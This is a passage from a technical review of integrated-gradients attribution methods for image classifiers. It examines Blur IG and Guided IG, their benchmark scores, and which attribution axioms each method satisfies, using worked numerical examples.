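The finding is a useful discovery about the network, but any method that gives each pixel a signed attribution, including IG, could have produced the same comparison. Xu and colleagues present the finding as a benefit of looking at the frequency domain, but these frequencies are pitches, which are positions on the spectrogram and are unrelated to the amount of blur. The bridge and the Maltese dog better show what Blur IG's path adds, because those findings depend on the order in which detail returns.

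## Guided IG (2021), which lets the model choose the path

Blur IG's path depends only on the photograph, so it uses the same blurred images for every network. Guided IG's path also depends on the network. It starts from a baseline, usually a black image, and computes the gradient of the class score there. It then moves only the pixels with the smallest absolute gradients towards their values in the photograph, computes the gradient again at the new image, and repeats until every pixel matches the photograph. Kapishnikov and colleagues chose this rule to address what they thought caused the grain in IG's maps.

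### Gradients that point sideways

Let $g_i$ be the gradient for pixel $i$ at some image on IG's straight line, and let $d_i = x_i - x'_i$ be the distance that the pixel travels in all. The score changes along the line at the rate

$$\frac{dF}{d\alpha} = \sum_i g_i\,d_i$$

Each term on the right is the rate at which one pixel accumulates attribution. The terms can be large even when their sum is close to zero, because positive and negative terms can cancel. Kapishnikov and colleagues found that, as a photograph brightened from black, the score almost stopped changing after about 30% of the way, but the gradient was still large. They report that the gradient was an order of magnitude larger than its component along the line, so most of it was perpendicular to the line.

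Their explanation is that images with very high or very low scores lie just off the line. If two images a distance $r$ apart score 0 and 1, the score climbs at an average rate of $1/r$ between them, which is steep when $r$ is small. In an abstract on Google Research's website, Kapishnikov and colleagues call these neighbours adversarial examples. The published abstract mentions only noise that accumulates along the path.

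Sideways gradients give background pixels attribution because they tend to point in similar directions from step to step, so they add up instead of averaging out. Suppose an irrelevant pixel collects either 0.01 or −0.01 on each of 100 steps. Its total will typically be about 0.1 in size if the signs are random, but 1 if they are all the same. For a photograph of a house finch, Kapishnikov and colleagues compared the gradients at 10%, 50% and 90% of the path with those at all the other steps, and found that their directions tended to correlate.

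The tenfold gap proves little, because a gradient in a random direction would typically produce a much larger one. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs, counting the three colours separately, and in a space with that many dimensions almost every direction is nearly at right angles to any given line. The component of a random gradient along the line would typically be about 1/388 of the gradient's length.

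The correlation is better evidence, but it isn't conclusive either. In a linear model, the gradient is the same at every step, so the correlation is perfect. Large positive and negative attributions may cancel in the total, but each is still correct because each pixel does raise or lower the score. Calling the sideways part noise assumes that the pixels involved don't affect the network's score. That is plausible for specks on a blank background, but the plots, which each cover a single photograph, don't test it. The 2023 IDGI paper gives a competing explanation of the noise.

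### An objective for the path

The 2021 paper introduces adaptive path methods, in which the path may depend on the model as well as on the baseline and the input. The attribution integral stays the same and completeness still holds. But $F$ is the score for one class, so the method uses different paths to explain "cat" and "dog" in the same photograph, where IG would use one set of images for both. Because the path depends on $F$, the method also no longer satisfies linearity.

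To say which path is best, Kapishnikov and colleagues defined the noise of a path $\gamma$ as

$$\ell_{\text{noise}} = \sum_{i}\int_0^1 \left|\frac{\partial F(\gamma(\alpha))}{\partial \gamma_i(\alpha)}\,\frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\right| d\alpha$$

This is the usual attribution integral with an absolute value inside it. Without the absolute value, the sum would be $F(x) - F(x')$ on every path. The noise is therefore at least $|F(x) - F(x')|$, and any excess comes from contributions that cancel one another.

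The definition counts a negative contribution as noise even when that part of the image really does lower the class score. In the XRAI paper's photograph of a cat and a dog, adding the cat first gives contributions of 1.0 and −0.4 to the "cat" score, for a noise of 1.4. Adding the dog first gives about 0 and 0.6, for a noise of 0.6. A path that minimises noise would therefore hide the dog's negative effect, which XRAI uses to rank the dog last.

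Nobody can find the best path for a real network, because that would require knowing the score at every possible image. Guided IG instead uses a greedy rule that tries to minimize the noise added at each step. Suppose the next step must bring the image closer to the photograph by a fixed total amount. Moving pixel $i$ by $\Delta_i$ adds about $|g_i|\,\Delta_i$ to the noise, so the step that adds the least noise moves the pixels with the smallest $|g_i|$.

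A step along a small gradient can make later gradients larger. Take $F = -0.1x_1 + 0.2x_2 + 0.3x_1x_2$, with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,1)$. At the start, the absolute gradients are 0.1 for $x_1$ and 0.2 for $x_2$, so the greedy rule moves $x_1$ first. This raises the gradient of $x_2$ from 0.2 to 0.5, and $x_2$ still has to move all the way from 0 to 1.

| Path | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ | Noise |
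|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy ($x_1$, then $x_2$) | −0.10 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Straight line | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.43 |
| $x_2$, then $x_1$ | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

Here the greedy path has the most noise of the three, so IG does better by Guided IG's own standard. Trained networks may rarely behave like this. Computing $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ on both paths for many photographs would test this directly, but the paper doesn't report this comparison.

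### The algorithm on four pixels

The published pseudocode takes a number of steps $T$ (200 in the experiments) and a fraction $p$ of pixels that may move at once (10%). It measures the distance between two images by adding up the absolute differences of all their pixels. Step $t$ then works as follows:

1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Set aside the pixels that have already reached their final values.
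3. Select the fraction $p$ of pixels with the smallest absolute gradients.
4. Move each selected pixel by the same proportion $\delta$ of its remaining way, where $\delta$ brings the total distance down to $1 - t/T$ of the original.
5. Multiply each pixel's movement by its gradient and add the result to its attribution.
6. If the selected pixels all arrive before the image has covered the required distance, select another batch by the same gradients and continue.

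Suppose an image has four pixels that must go from 0 to 1, with absolute gradients of 0.02, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.9. Half the pixels may move at once and there are four steps. The total distance is 4, so each step has to cover 1. Pixels 1 and 3 have the smallest gradients and a distance of 2 left between them, which makes $\delta = 1/2$, so both move to 0.5. If all the gradients are positive and happen to stay constant, the four steps go like this:

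| Step | Pixels that move | Image afterwards | Attribution added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 3 | 0.5, 0, 0.5, 0 | 0.01, 0, 0.005, 0 |
| 2 | 1 and 3 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01, 0, 0.005, 0 |
| 3 | 2 and 4 | 1, 0.5, 1, 0.5 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.45 |
| 4 | 2 and 4 | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0.25, 0, 0.45 |

The totals are 0.02, 0.5, 0.01 and 0.9, the same as IG's, because the path doesn't matter when the gradients are constant. Guided IG differs from IG only when the gradients change. If the gradient of pixel 1 jumped to 0.7 after the first step, that pixel would stop at 0.5, and pixels 2 and 3 would move instead. Pixel 1 would continue once its gradient dropped or the other pixels finished. Every pixel must eventually reach its value in the input image, so waiting sometimes only delays a steep stretch.

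Each step requires one gradient computation, as in IG. A program that runs IG can construct all 200 images in advance and send them through the network together. But Guided IG uses the gradient at one image to construct the next, so the steps for a single photograph have to run one after another, and only separate photographs can be processed in parallel.

### Credit goes to the pixels that move last

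The order in which pixels move affects how credit is divided between pixels that interact. Let $F = x_1x_2 + 0.01x_2$, again from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. IG gives 0.50 to $x_1$ and 0.51 to $x_2$, which looks fair for two inputs that matter almost equally. Under the greedy rule, $x_1$ moves first because its gradient at the start is 0, while that of $x_2$ is 0.01. As $x_1$ moves, its gradient stays at 0 and that of $x_2$ rises to 1.01. The attributions are therefore 0 for $x_1$ and 1.01 for $x_2$.

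If the coefficient were 0 instead of 0.01, the gradients would tie, both pixels would move together, and each would get 1/2. A tiny change in the model can therefore switch the credit from an even split to all or nothing.

Something similar may happen in photographs. If a network recognizes a bird only when both its bill and its wing are visible, Guided IG waits longer to change whichever part has the larger gradients in a nearly black image, and gives that part most of the credit. This concentrates the map, which people tend to like, but it also makes a blank wing poor evidence that the network didn't use the wing.

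### Anchors

The path that exactly minimises $\ell_{\text{noise}}$ could go anywhere in image space. On the greedy path, each pixel moves only towards its final value, so it stays between its values in the baseline and the photograph. The images along this path can still look odd, with some pixels at full brightness beside others that are still black.

Kapishnikov and colleagues therefore considered a second objective, which adds a penalty for distance from the straight line:

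$$\ell_{\text{noise}} + \lambda\int_0^1 \big\|\gamma(\alpha) - \gamma^{\text{IG}}(\alpha)\big\|\,d\alpha$$

Here $\gamma^{\text{IG}}$ is IG's path. With $\lambda = 0$ only the noise counts, and with a very large $\lambda$ the best path is the straight line. They approximated this objective with anchors, points on the straight line through which the Guided IG path has to pass. With $K$ anchors, the $k$-th one is the image

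$$x' + \frac{k}{K+1}\,(x - x')$$

and the algorithm runs separately on each of the $K+1$ segments. The paper writes GIG($K$) for this version, so GIG(0) has no anchors. In the four-pixel example, a single anchor would require all four pixels to stand at 0.5 halfway through. With 20 anchors, no pixel can get ahead of another by more than 1/21 of its way. A program can also compute the anchors in advance, so it could run the segments side by side, although the steps within each segment would still have to wait for one another.

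The paper gives two reasons for staying near the line. Images there are less likely to differ from everything the network has seen, and a shorter path takes less computation to approximate. The second reason doesn't apply to anchors, because they don't shorten the path. Going from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$ one pixel at a time takes a path of length 2, and adding anchors turns it into a staircase of the same length. The straight line has length 1.41. In an image with $N$ inputs, the greedy path can be up to $\sqrt{N}$ times as long as the straight line, with or without anchors.

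In *Manifold-Aligned Guided Integrated Gradients for Reliable Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) object to both the greedy path and the anchors. They treat realistic images as a thin curved surface in the space of all possible images. A path can stay on this surface only if many pixels change in coordination, as they do when an edge shifts. Guided IG changes some pixels and freezes the others, so almost every step has a part that points off the surface. Smaller steps don't help, because that part shrinks in proportion to the step size, while the amount that the surface's curvature can make up for shrinks with the square of the step size. They write that anchors limit the drift but bring back the reliance on the noisy straight line that Guided IG was meant to end.

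The argument describes well how the path goes wrong, but it is less of a proof than it appears. It assumes that a step starts on the surface, and a path from a black image probably doesn't start there. The result on accumulated drift is an upper bound, so it cannot show that the drift is large. The 2021 experiments can partly show how anchors affect the maps.

### The closed-path test

Kapishnikov and colleagues also looked for a case where they could define the correct attributions. They took the correct attribution between two images to be the average over all possible paths. When the two images are the same, this average is zero for every pixel, because each path can also be followed in reverse, which gives the opposite attributions.

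The test computes each method's attributions along the three legs of a triangle, from a photograph to one random point, then to a second, and back to the photograph. It adds the attributions from the three legs pixel by pixel, and any nonzero total counts as error. The test used 200 ImageNet photographs with 50 random triangles each, for 10,000 samples per network.

| Mean squared error | MobileNet | Inception | ResNet |
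|---|---|---|---|
| IG | $3.82\times10^{-7}$ | $5.94\times10^{-7}$ | $6.71\times10^{-7}$ |
| Guided IG | $0.73\times10^{-7}$ | $1.44\times10^{-7}$ | $1.86\times10^{-7}$ |

Guided IG's error is four times smaller than IG's on Inception, and 3.6 to 5.2 times smaller across the three networks. But the test favors small attributions, so a method that gave every pixel zero would score perfectly. Halving all of IG's attributions wouldn't change how its maps look, but it would cut its squared error by a factor of four, to $1.48\times10^{-7}$ on Inception, almost exactly Guided IG's score. Guided IG keeps contributions small by design, so it has an advantage on this test whether or not its maps are right.

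Completeness requires the attributions on each leg to add up to the change in score. This rules out returning zeros or halving the attributions, but it allows a method that divides the change in score equally among all pixels. That method's attributions cancel exactly over any loop, and its maps are a uniform grey.

The result also depends on the shape of the loop. If the path went to one random point and straight back, IG would retrace its own line and have zero error. Guided IG would not, because it moves the pixels with small gradients first in both directions. In the example with $F = x_1x_2 + 0.01x_2$, its attributions are 0 and 1.01 on the way out and about −0.51 and −0.50 on the way back, leaving an error of about 0.5 on each input. So Guided IG did better than IG on loops with two random points, but would do worse on loops with one. The test shows that the greedy rule reduces contributions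 between random points, as intended, but it can't show which map of a bird is more accurate.

### Photographs and retinas

The localisation tests again use AUC to score how well each map matches a region marked by people. Kapishnikov and colleagues used about 4,000 ImageNet photographs for each of three networks, 5,000 photographs from Open Images (another public collection), and 165 retinal photographs with a network that predicts diabetic retinopathy. They kept only photographs whose marked class was among the network's top five predictions. All scores below use a black baseline where the method needs one.

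| Method | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | ImageNet, MobileNet | Open Images | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge detector | 0.610 | 0.611 | 0.611 | 0.606 | 0.643 |
| Plain gradient | 0.634 | 0.650 | 0.614 | 0.505 | 0.801 |
| IG | 0.655 | 0.669 | 0.629 | 0.557 | 0.833 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.663 | 0.652 | 0.619 | 0.830 |
| GIG(0) | 0.712 | 0.711 | 0.705 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| GIG(20) | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.691 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
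| Grad-CAM | 0.761 | 0.755 | 0.776 | 0.474 | 0.837 |
| SmoothGrad with IG | 0.773 | 0.781 | 0.742 | 0.662 | 0.637 |
| SmoothGrad with GIG(20) | 0.795 | 0.799 | 0.767 | 0.685 | 0.645 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.765 | 0.762 | 0.731 | 0.631 | 0.793 |
| XRAI with GIG(0) | 0.829 | 0.821 | 0.838 | 0.718 | 0.630 |
| XRAI with GIG(20) | 0.819 | 0.809 | 0.808 | 0.719 | 0.831 |

On ImageNet, Guided IG without anchors, or GIG(0), scored about 0.04 to 0.08 higher than IG and Blur IG. Guided IG still scored lower than Grad-CAM on all three networks, and lower than IG with SmoothGrad. Adding SmoothGrad to GIG(0) raised its score to about that of IG with SmoothGrad (0.776 against 0.773 on Inception), and Kapishnikov and colleagues concluded that Guided IG and SmoothGrad probably remove the same noise. Only combining SmoothGrad with the 20-anchor version gave a further gain, of about 0.02.

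Grad-CAM scores 0.474 on Open Images, which is worse than chance, although it does well on every other dataset. The paper doesn't comment on this, and Guided IG's lead over Grad-CAM on Open Images deserves little weight until someone explains the low score.

On retinal images, GIG(0) scored 0.619, below both IG (0.833) and an edge detector that doesn't use the network (0.643). With twenty anchors, the score rose to 0.863, the best in the column.

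| Anchors | ImageNet, Inception | Open Images | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.712 | 0.630 | 0.619 |
| 10 | 0.702 | 0.626 | 0.850 |
| 20 | 0.696 | 0.624 | 0.863 |
| 40 | 0.690 | 0.615 | 0.865 |
| IG (the limit of many anchors) | 0.655 | 0.557 | 0.833 |

Kapishnikov and colleagues remark that Guided IG seems to rely on anchors for the retina dataset, but they don't say why. SmoothGrad also did badly on this dataset, which they attribute to its smoothing, since sparse maps work better there. That can't be the reason for GIG(0)'s poor result, because GIG(0) does no smoothing.

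One possible cause is that the path creates signs of disease. On the way from black to the photograph, a pixel with a large gradient stays black while the retina around it fills in. Haemorrhages and the tiny bulges in blood vessels that mark retinopathy are dark spots, according to Xu and colleagues, so the network may classify a retina with stray black pixels as diseased. Attribution would then go to the pixels that lagged. With 20 anchors, no pixel can lag by more than 1/21 of its way, so the spots would be faint. This is a guess, but it could be tested simply by running the network on images from the middle of the path and checking the score. If it is right, unanchored Guided IG introduces false features along its path, which Blur IG was built to avoid.

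Kim and colleagues would expect roughly this collapse from a path that leaves the realistic images. The scores with anchors fit their argument less well. If anchors simply brought back the straight line's noise, GIG(40) should score about the same as IG. But on ImageNet with Inception, GIG(40) scores 0.035 above IG, compared with 0.057 for GIG(0), and on retinas it beats both IG and GIG(0).

The paper gives no error bars. If the AUC varied between photographs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 4,000 of them would have a standard error of about 0.003, and the ImageNet gains could not be due to chance. For the 165 retina images, the standard error would be about 0.016, roughly half the 0.030 lead over IG. Different methods' scores on the same image tend to rise and fall together, which would make the comparison somewhat more precise than this. The sharp drop in GIG(0)'s score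 is far too large to be due to chance.

### Information curves, and Guided IG inside XRAI

The 2021 paper also reports the softmax information curve (SIC), which scores a map by how quickly the network's confidence recovers as a blurred photograph sharpens. These results are averages over a black and a white baseline.

| Method | ImageNet, Inception | ImageNet, ResNet | ImageNet, MobileNet | Open Images |
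|---|---|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.499 | 0.544 | 0.402 | 0.694 |
| Blur IG | 0.501 | 0.560 | 0.411 | 0.659 |
| GIG(0) | 0.516 | 0.550 | 0.423 | 0.634 |
| GIG(20) | 0.546 | 0.584 | 0.453 | 0.701 |
| GIG(40) | 0.551 | 0.592 | 0.453 | 0.734 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.739 | 0.763 | 0.691 | 0.662 |
| XRAI with IG | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.671 | 0.843 |
| XRAI with GIG(40) | 0.752 | 0.771 | 0.692 | 0.866 |

Without anchors, Guided IG has a slightly higher SIC score than IG on ImageNet and a much lower one on Open Images. Adding anchors improves SIC in every case but worsens localisation on photographs. On Inception, with the same pair of baselines, going from 0 to 40 anchors raises SIC from 0.516 to 0.551 and lowers the localisation AUC from 0.738 to 0.706. Kapishnikov and colleagues suggest 20 anchors as a default, which seems sensible mainly because it avoids very poor results on retina images.

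Grad-CAM scores much higher than Guided IG's pixel maps on all three ImageNet networks, for example 0.739 against 0.551 on Inception. Grouping pixels into regions with XRAI closes that gap. XRAI with GIG(40) outscores Grad-CAM by 0.001 to 0.013 on ImageNet, but XRAI with ordinary IG was already close. On Inception, using regions raises IG's score by 0.237, and replacing IG with Guided IG inside XRAI adds another 0.016.

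For localisation, the gain from putting Guided IG into XRAI is larger, but it depends on the baseline. These are the AUC scores for ImageNet with Inception:

| Baseline | IG | GIG(0) | XRAI with IG | XRAI with GIG(0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.655 | 0.712 | 0.765 | 0.829 |
| Black and white | 0.667 | 0.738 | 0.820 | 0.854 |
| Two random | 0.689 | 0.722 | 0.843 | 0.843 |

With a black baseline, Guided IG raises XRAI's score from 0.765 to 0.829. But XRAI normally uses both a black and a white baseline, because the black one alone works badly. With that pair the gain is 0.034, and with two random baselines it disappears. Much of the improvement with the black baseline therefore makes up for a weakness that XRAI doesn't normally have. On Open Images with two random baselines, unanchored Guided IG lowers XRAI's score from 0.747 to 0.674.

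### Does the baseline still matter?

Kapishnikov and colleagues write that Guided IG performs well whatever the baseline. This is a fair claim for ImageNet. On the Inception model, GIG(0)'s AUC varies by 0.026 across the three baselines, and its lowest score is above IG's highest.

On retina images, however, Guided IG's advantage over IG almost disappears when two random baselines replace the black one. GIG(20) drops from 0.863 to 0.792, while IG drops from 0.833 to 0.791. GIG(0) scores 0.510 with random baselines, which is close to chance. Blur IG, which needs no separate baseline, scores 0.830, higher than every version of Guided IG that starts from random images.

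Like IG, Guided IG gives zero attribution to pixels that match the baseline. Such a pixel already has its final value when the path begins, so the algorithm never changes it. With a black baseline, the centre of the black beetle in the XRAI paper's photograph would be as blank on a Guided IG map as on an IG map.

### "Nearly every experiment"

Kapishnikov and colleagues claim in the published abstract that Guided IG "outperforms other, related methods in nearly every experiment". In the abstract on Google Research's site, they claim only that it outperforms IG on the three kinds of images.

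Whether the stronger claim holds depends on which methods count as related. With one fixed setting, GIG(20) beats both IG and Blur IG in all five localisation columns and all four SIC columns. The margins range from 0.005 to about 0.04 and are under 0.01 in two of the nine columns. These results are solid support for Guided IG for someone who has decided to use a pixel-level path method with a black or black-and-white baseline.

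GIG(20) scores lower than Grad-CAM in all six ImageNet comparisons, out of nine in total. It also scores lower than SmoothGrad with IG in four of the five localisation columns. In every column, the highest score comes from some version of Guided IG, usually one used inside XRAI. But the best number of anchors is 0 in some columns, 20 in others and 40 in the SIC tests, and nobody could have known which to pick without looking at the scores. With the number fixed at 20, XRAI with Guided IG still has a higher AUC on photographs than every method without Guided IG, but on retinas its AUC is slightly lower than those of IG and Grad-CAM.

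The paper's appendix is more balanced than its abstract. It shows a random selection of photographs on which IG located the object better than Guided IG, a selection on which Guided IG did better, and a set on which Grad-CAM did better than both. It reports only averages, though, so readers can't tell how often each case occurs.

### Scores that don't carry over

In the 2021 table, GIG(0) has an AUC of 0.712 on Inception, which is 0.057 higher than black-baseline IG and 0.050 higher than Blur IG. Comparing that AUC with results from earlier papers would suggest instead that Guided IG was a step backwards, because Kapishnikov and colleagues reported 0.710 for black-baseline IG in 2019 and Xu and colleagues reported 0.738 for Blur IG in 2020.

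| AUC on ImageNet | Reported in 2020 | Reported in 2021 (Inception) |
|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | 0.710 | 0.655 |
| IG, black and white baselines | 0.729 | 0.667 |
| Blur IG | 0.738 | 0.662 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.742 | 0.761 |
| XRAI with IG, black and white baselines | 0.836 | 0.820 |

The 2020 figures for IG, Grad-CAM and XRAI match those of 2019 to the third decimal, so scores from those two papers can be compared directly. The 2021 scores can't be compared with them because the tests used a different network and set of photographs. In 2020, Xu and colleagues tested Inception v1 on 9,684 photographs with rectangles drawn around the objects. The 2021 tests used Inception v2 on 3,965 photographs, and left out those where the marked class was not among the network's top five predictions.

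IG's score fell by 0.055 between the two papers while Grad-CAM's rose by 0.019, so no simple correction would convert one set of scores into the other. SIC scores also changed unevenly. Between 2019 and 2021, IG with black and white baselines fell from 0.601 to 0.499 on an Inception network, while XRAI rose from 0.720 to 0.736. Blur IG scored almost the same on the retinal tests in 2020 (0.831) and 2021 (0.830), but the earlier test used 141 images and the later one used 165.

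## Which axioms the three methods keep, 2021 to 2024

The papers that introduced IG and Blur IG both claim that only path methods satisfy a short list of axioms. Neither paper proves this, and both instead cite Eric Friedman's cost-sharing theorem, which does not cover neural networks as stated. Theorists have since corrected the argument for IG, but the corrected version does not cover Blur IG. Guided IG never satisfied all the original axioms.

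### What Friedman's theorem covers

Suppose several towns share a water supply. Town $i$ demands $x_i$, and $F(x)$ is the total cost. Friedman assumes that the cost is zero when nobody demands anything, that it never falls when a town demands more, and that no town pays a negative share. Under these assumptions, a way of dividing the cost satisfies completeness, linearity and dummy exactly when it is a path method with monotone paths, or an average of such methods. On a monotone path, each $x_i$ moves only towards its final value.

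Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn objected in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) that classifiers break these assumptions. Brightening a pixel can lower a class score, so attributions must be allowed to be negative, and the axioms then also admit non-monotone paths, along which an input can rise and then fall. Their counterexample is $F = x_1x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(1,0)$. The path goes from $(0,0)$ up to $(0,1)$, across to $(1,1)$ and down to $(1,0)$. The step across gives $x_1$ an attribution of 1, and the step down gives $x_2$ an attribution of −1. Completeness holds because $F$ is zero at both ends, and linearity and dummy hold as they do on any fixed path. On a monotone path, $x_2$ would stay at 0 and both attributions would be 0, so no average of monotone paths can give $(1, -1)$.

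The counterexample is still a path method, so it refutes the 2017 claim if "path method" there means one with a monotone path, but not if it allows any path. Sundararajan and colleagues described their paths as monotone in the text but left the condition out of the formal definition. If they meant any path, Friedman's theorem doesn't support the claim, and Lundstrom and colleagues leave a version of it as an open conjecture.

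Xu and colleagues made a similar claim in the Blur IG paper, adding the axiom of affine scale invariance. Under this axiom, changing the units of one feature, say from Fahrenheit to Celsius, must not change the attributions if the model changes to match. Lundstrom and colleagues refuted this claim too, using a path that runs once around the edge of a square and then along its diagonal, stretched to fit any baseline and input. For $F = x_1x_2^2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, this path attributes $-2/3$ to $x_1$ and $5/3$ to $x_2$, although $F$ never falls when either feature rises.

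Blur IG does not satisfy the added axiom, affine scale invariance. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) observe in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* that this axiom forces a path method to use one path shape for every baseline and input, but the shape of a blur path depends on the photograph. Doubling the units of a single pixel also makes blurring spread twice as much of that pixel's light over its neighbours. Rescaling the whole photograph does not violate the axiom, because the blurred copies rescale with it, and this is probably the only version of the axiom that makes sense for pixels. Still, an argument for methods that satisfy the axiom one feature at a time does not support Blur IG.

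Sundararajan and colleagues' proof of completeness assumes only that the model is continuous and has a gradient almost everywhere, which is not enough. In *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out that the Cantor staircase function meets both conditions. It climbs from 0 to 1, but its slope is zero almost everywhere, so integrating the slope gives 0 instead of 1. Lerma and Lucas prove completeness for models with a bounded rate of change, provided the gradient exists at almost every point on the path. This last condition fails for $\max(x_1, x_2)$ on IG's path from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, where the partial derivatives don't exist at any point.

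### Non-decreasing positivity and the blur path

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the theorem by adding an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the score never falls along any monotone path from the baseline to the input, the axiom requires that no feature get a negative attribution. The only methods that satisfy this axiom together with completeness, linearity and dummy are the monotone path methods and their averages.

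The proof turns the classifier into a cost function so that Friedman's theorem applies. A smooth classifier has bounded slopes, so adding a steep enough linear function gives a sum that never decreases. After applying the theorem to this sum, the proof uses linearity to subtract the linear function's attributions. An extension covers networks with kinks, provided the paths spend almost no time at the kinks.

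A blur path need not be monotone. Take a row of three pixels that are grey, white and black, with brightness 0.5, 1 and 0. Heavy blur with mirrored borders turns all three into 0.5. As the row sharpens, the coarse pattern (bright on the left, dark on the right) returns first and brightens the grey pixel to about 0.6. The fine detail then brings it back to 0.5. Let $u$ run from 0 at full blur to 1 at the sharp image. Solving the diffusion equation on this grid gives the first two pixels the values

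$$L_1 = 0.5 + 0.25\,(u - u^3), \qquad L_2 = 0.5 + 0.5\,u^3$$

Let the score be the product $L_1L_2$. On a monotone path the grey pixel would stay at 0.5 and the white one would only brighten, so the score would never fall, and the axiom forbids negative attributions. Blur IG gives the grey pixel

$$\int L_2\,dL_1 = \int_0^1 \big(0.5 + 0.5u^3\big)\,0.25\,\big(1 - 3u^2\big)\,du = -\tfrac{1}{32}$$

and the white pixel $9/32$. These add up to the correct total of 0.25, but Blur IG has broken the axiom. Every monotone path gives 0 and 0.25.

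Whether this is a fault depends on what a negative attribution should mean. The grey pixel is darker in the sharp row than in a slightly blurred copy, and that last bit of darkening did lower the score. The axiom also has a drawback, since it allows only monotone paths, and on those a pixel that matches the baseline gets zero attribution. XRAI and Blur IG were both designed to solve this black-beetle problem. For photographs, giving up the axiom seems a reasonable trade-off, but a user then can't read a negative value on a Blur IG map as "this pixel's difference from the baseline counts against the class".

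### Other paths that preserve symmetry

The 2017 paper also claims that IG is the only path method that preserves symmetry. Lerma and Lucas proved only that if two features start at the same value and end at the same value, a strictly monotone path must keep them equal throughout to preserve symmetry between them. The axiom doesn't apply to features that start or end at different values, so the path doesn't have to be straight.

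Their example of a bent path adds a curve that vanishes whenever the two features match. They describe it as monotone, which is not true for all endpoints: on the way from $(0,0)$ to $(0.1, 1)$, the first feature begins by dropping below zero. But it is easy to find a path that works. Let feature $i$ follow

$$\gamma_i(\alpha) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\,\alpha^{\,1 + |x_i - x'_i|}$$

Matching features have the same exponent, so they stay equal. For $x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1, 0.5)$, this path gives attributions of about 0.29 and 0.21, while IG gives 0.25 to each. Lerma and Lucas call their own example artificial and would not prefer a curved path without some justification.

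Lundstrom and Razaviyayn closed this gap with affine scale invariance. When the baseline is all zeros and the input is all ones, every feature has the same starting and ending values, so symmetry requires a straight path. Affine scale invariance then requires a straight path for every other baseline and input. IG is therefore the only monotone path method that satisfies both axioms. They also derive IG from several other sets of axioms. One uses products such as $x_1^{100}x_2$ with a zero baseline, where IG divides the credit 100 to 1, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value divides it equally. Still, they think it unlikely that any single attribution method is best for every purpose.

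Blur IG does not preserve symmetry. Take a row of three pixels that are white, white and black, and let the score be the product of the two white pixels' values. Swapping those two pixels does not change the score, and their values match in both the sharp and the fully blurred row, so symmetry requires equal attributions. But the one beside the black pixel receives an attribution of $23/72$ and the other $17/72$, because blurring affects a pixel next to an edge differently from one further away. Xu and colleagues considered the symmetry axiom unsuited to photographs, so they would not count this as a loss.

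### Guided IG keeps symmetry

Kapishnikov and colleagues proved that Guided IG preserves symmetry. Suppose that swapping $x_1$ and $x_2$ never changes the score, and that the two pixels have equal values in the baseline and equal values in the photograph. They start out equal, and whenever they are equal, so are their gradients. The selection rule depends only on the size of a pixel's gradient and whether the pixel has reached its value in the photograph, so it selects both or neither. When both are selected, they have the same distance to cover and move at the same rate, so they stay equal along the whole path and receive the same attribution. The proof requires that the rule treat tied pixels alike. The published pseudocode does this, but a program that sorted the pixels and took exactly the first 10% could select only one of two tied pixels.

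*Guided Integrated Gradients: An Adaptive Path Method for Removing Noise* states that Guided IG can preserve symmetry without contradicting the uniqueness of IG. The uniqueness proof takes a path that isn't straight and constructs a model on which that path breaks symmetry, whereas IG's straight path preserves symmetry for every model. Guided IG chooses its path only after the model is given, and there may be many paths that preserve symmetry for that model.

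Guided IG's symmetry guarantee applies only when the two inputs are exactly equal, and a tiny difference between them can make their attributions very unequal. For $F = x_1x_2$ from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$, the two inputs rise together and get 1/2 each. Suppose the input is instead $(1, 0.999)$, a difference of less than one grey level out of 255. As soon as $x_1$ is slightly ahead, its gradient, which equals $x_2$, is the smaller of the two. Guided IG then moves $x_1$ alone, which puts it further ahead. With enough steps, the attributions approach 0 and 0.999, while IG still gives about 0.5 to each. Lundstrom and colleagues proved that IG's attributions change only gradually with the input if the model's gradient does. This example shows that Guided IG has no such guarantee, even for a model as smooth as a product.

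### Guided IG loses linearity

Let $F = x_1x_2 + \varepsilon x_1$, with a small positive $\varepsilon$, and let the path run from $(0,0)$ to $(1,1)$. As in the earlier example with $x_1x_2 + 0.01x_2$, the input with the smaller starting gradient moves first and receives zero attribution. Here that input is $x_2$. Let $H = -\varepsilon x_1$, whose attribution goes entirely to $x_1$ on any path.

| Model | Attribution of $x_1$ | Attribution of $x_2$ |
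|---|---|---|
| $F = x_1x_2 + \varepsilon x_1$ | $1 + \varepsilon$ | 0 |
| $H = -\varepsilon x_1$ | $-\varepsilon$ | 0 |
| Sum of the two rows above | 1 | 0 |
| $F + H = x_1x_2$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Linearity requires the last two rows to match. They differ by half the total credit however small $\varepsilon$ is.

Guided Integrated Gradients satisfies only part of the linearity axiom. Doubling a model's output doubles every gradient, which leaves the order of the pixels unchanged and doubles the attributions. Reversing the sign of the output reverses the sign of the attributions. But if two models have different paths, the attributions for their sum need not equal the sum of their attributions.

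A defender of Guided IG could reply that people explain one fixed network, so a property that compares different networks doesn't matter to them. Kapishnikov and colleagues make a similar point about symmetry, noting that in practice one always computes attributions for a given function. They leave the question open for linearity, listing additivity among the properties worth further study.

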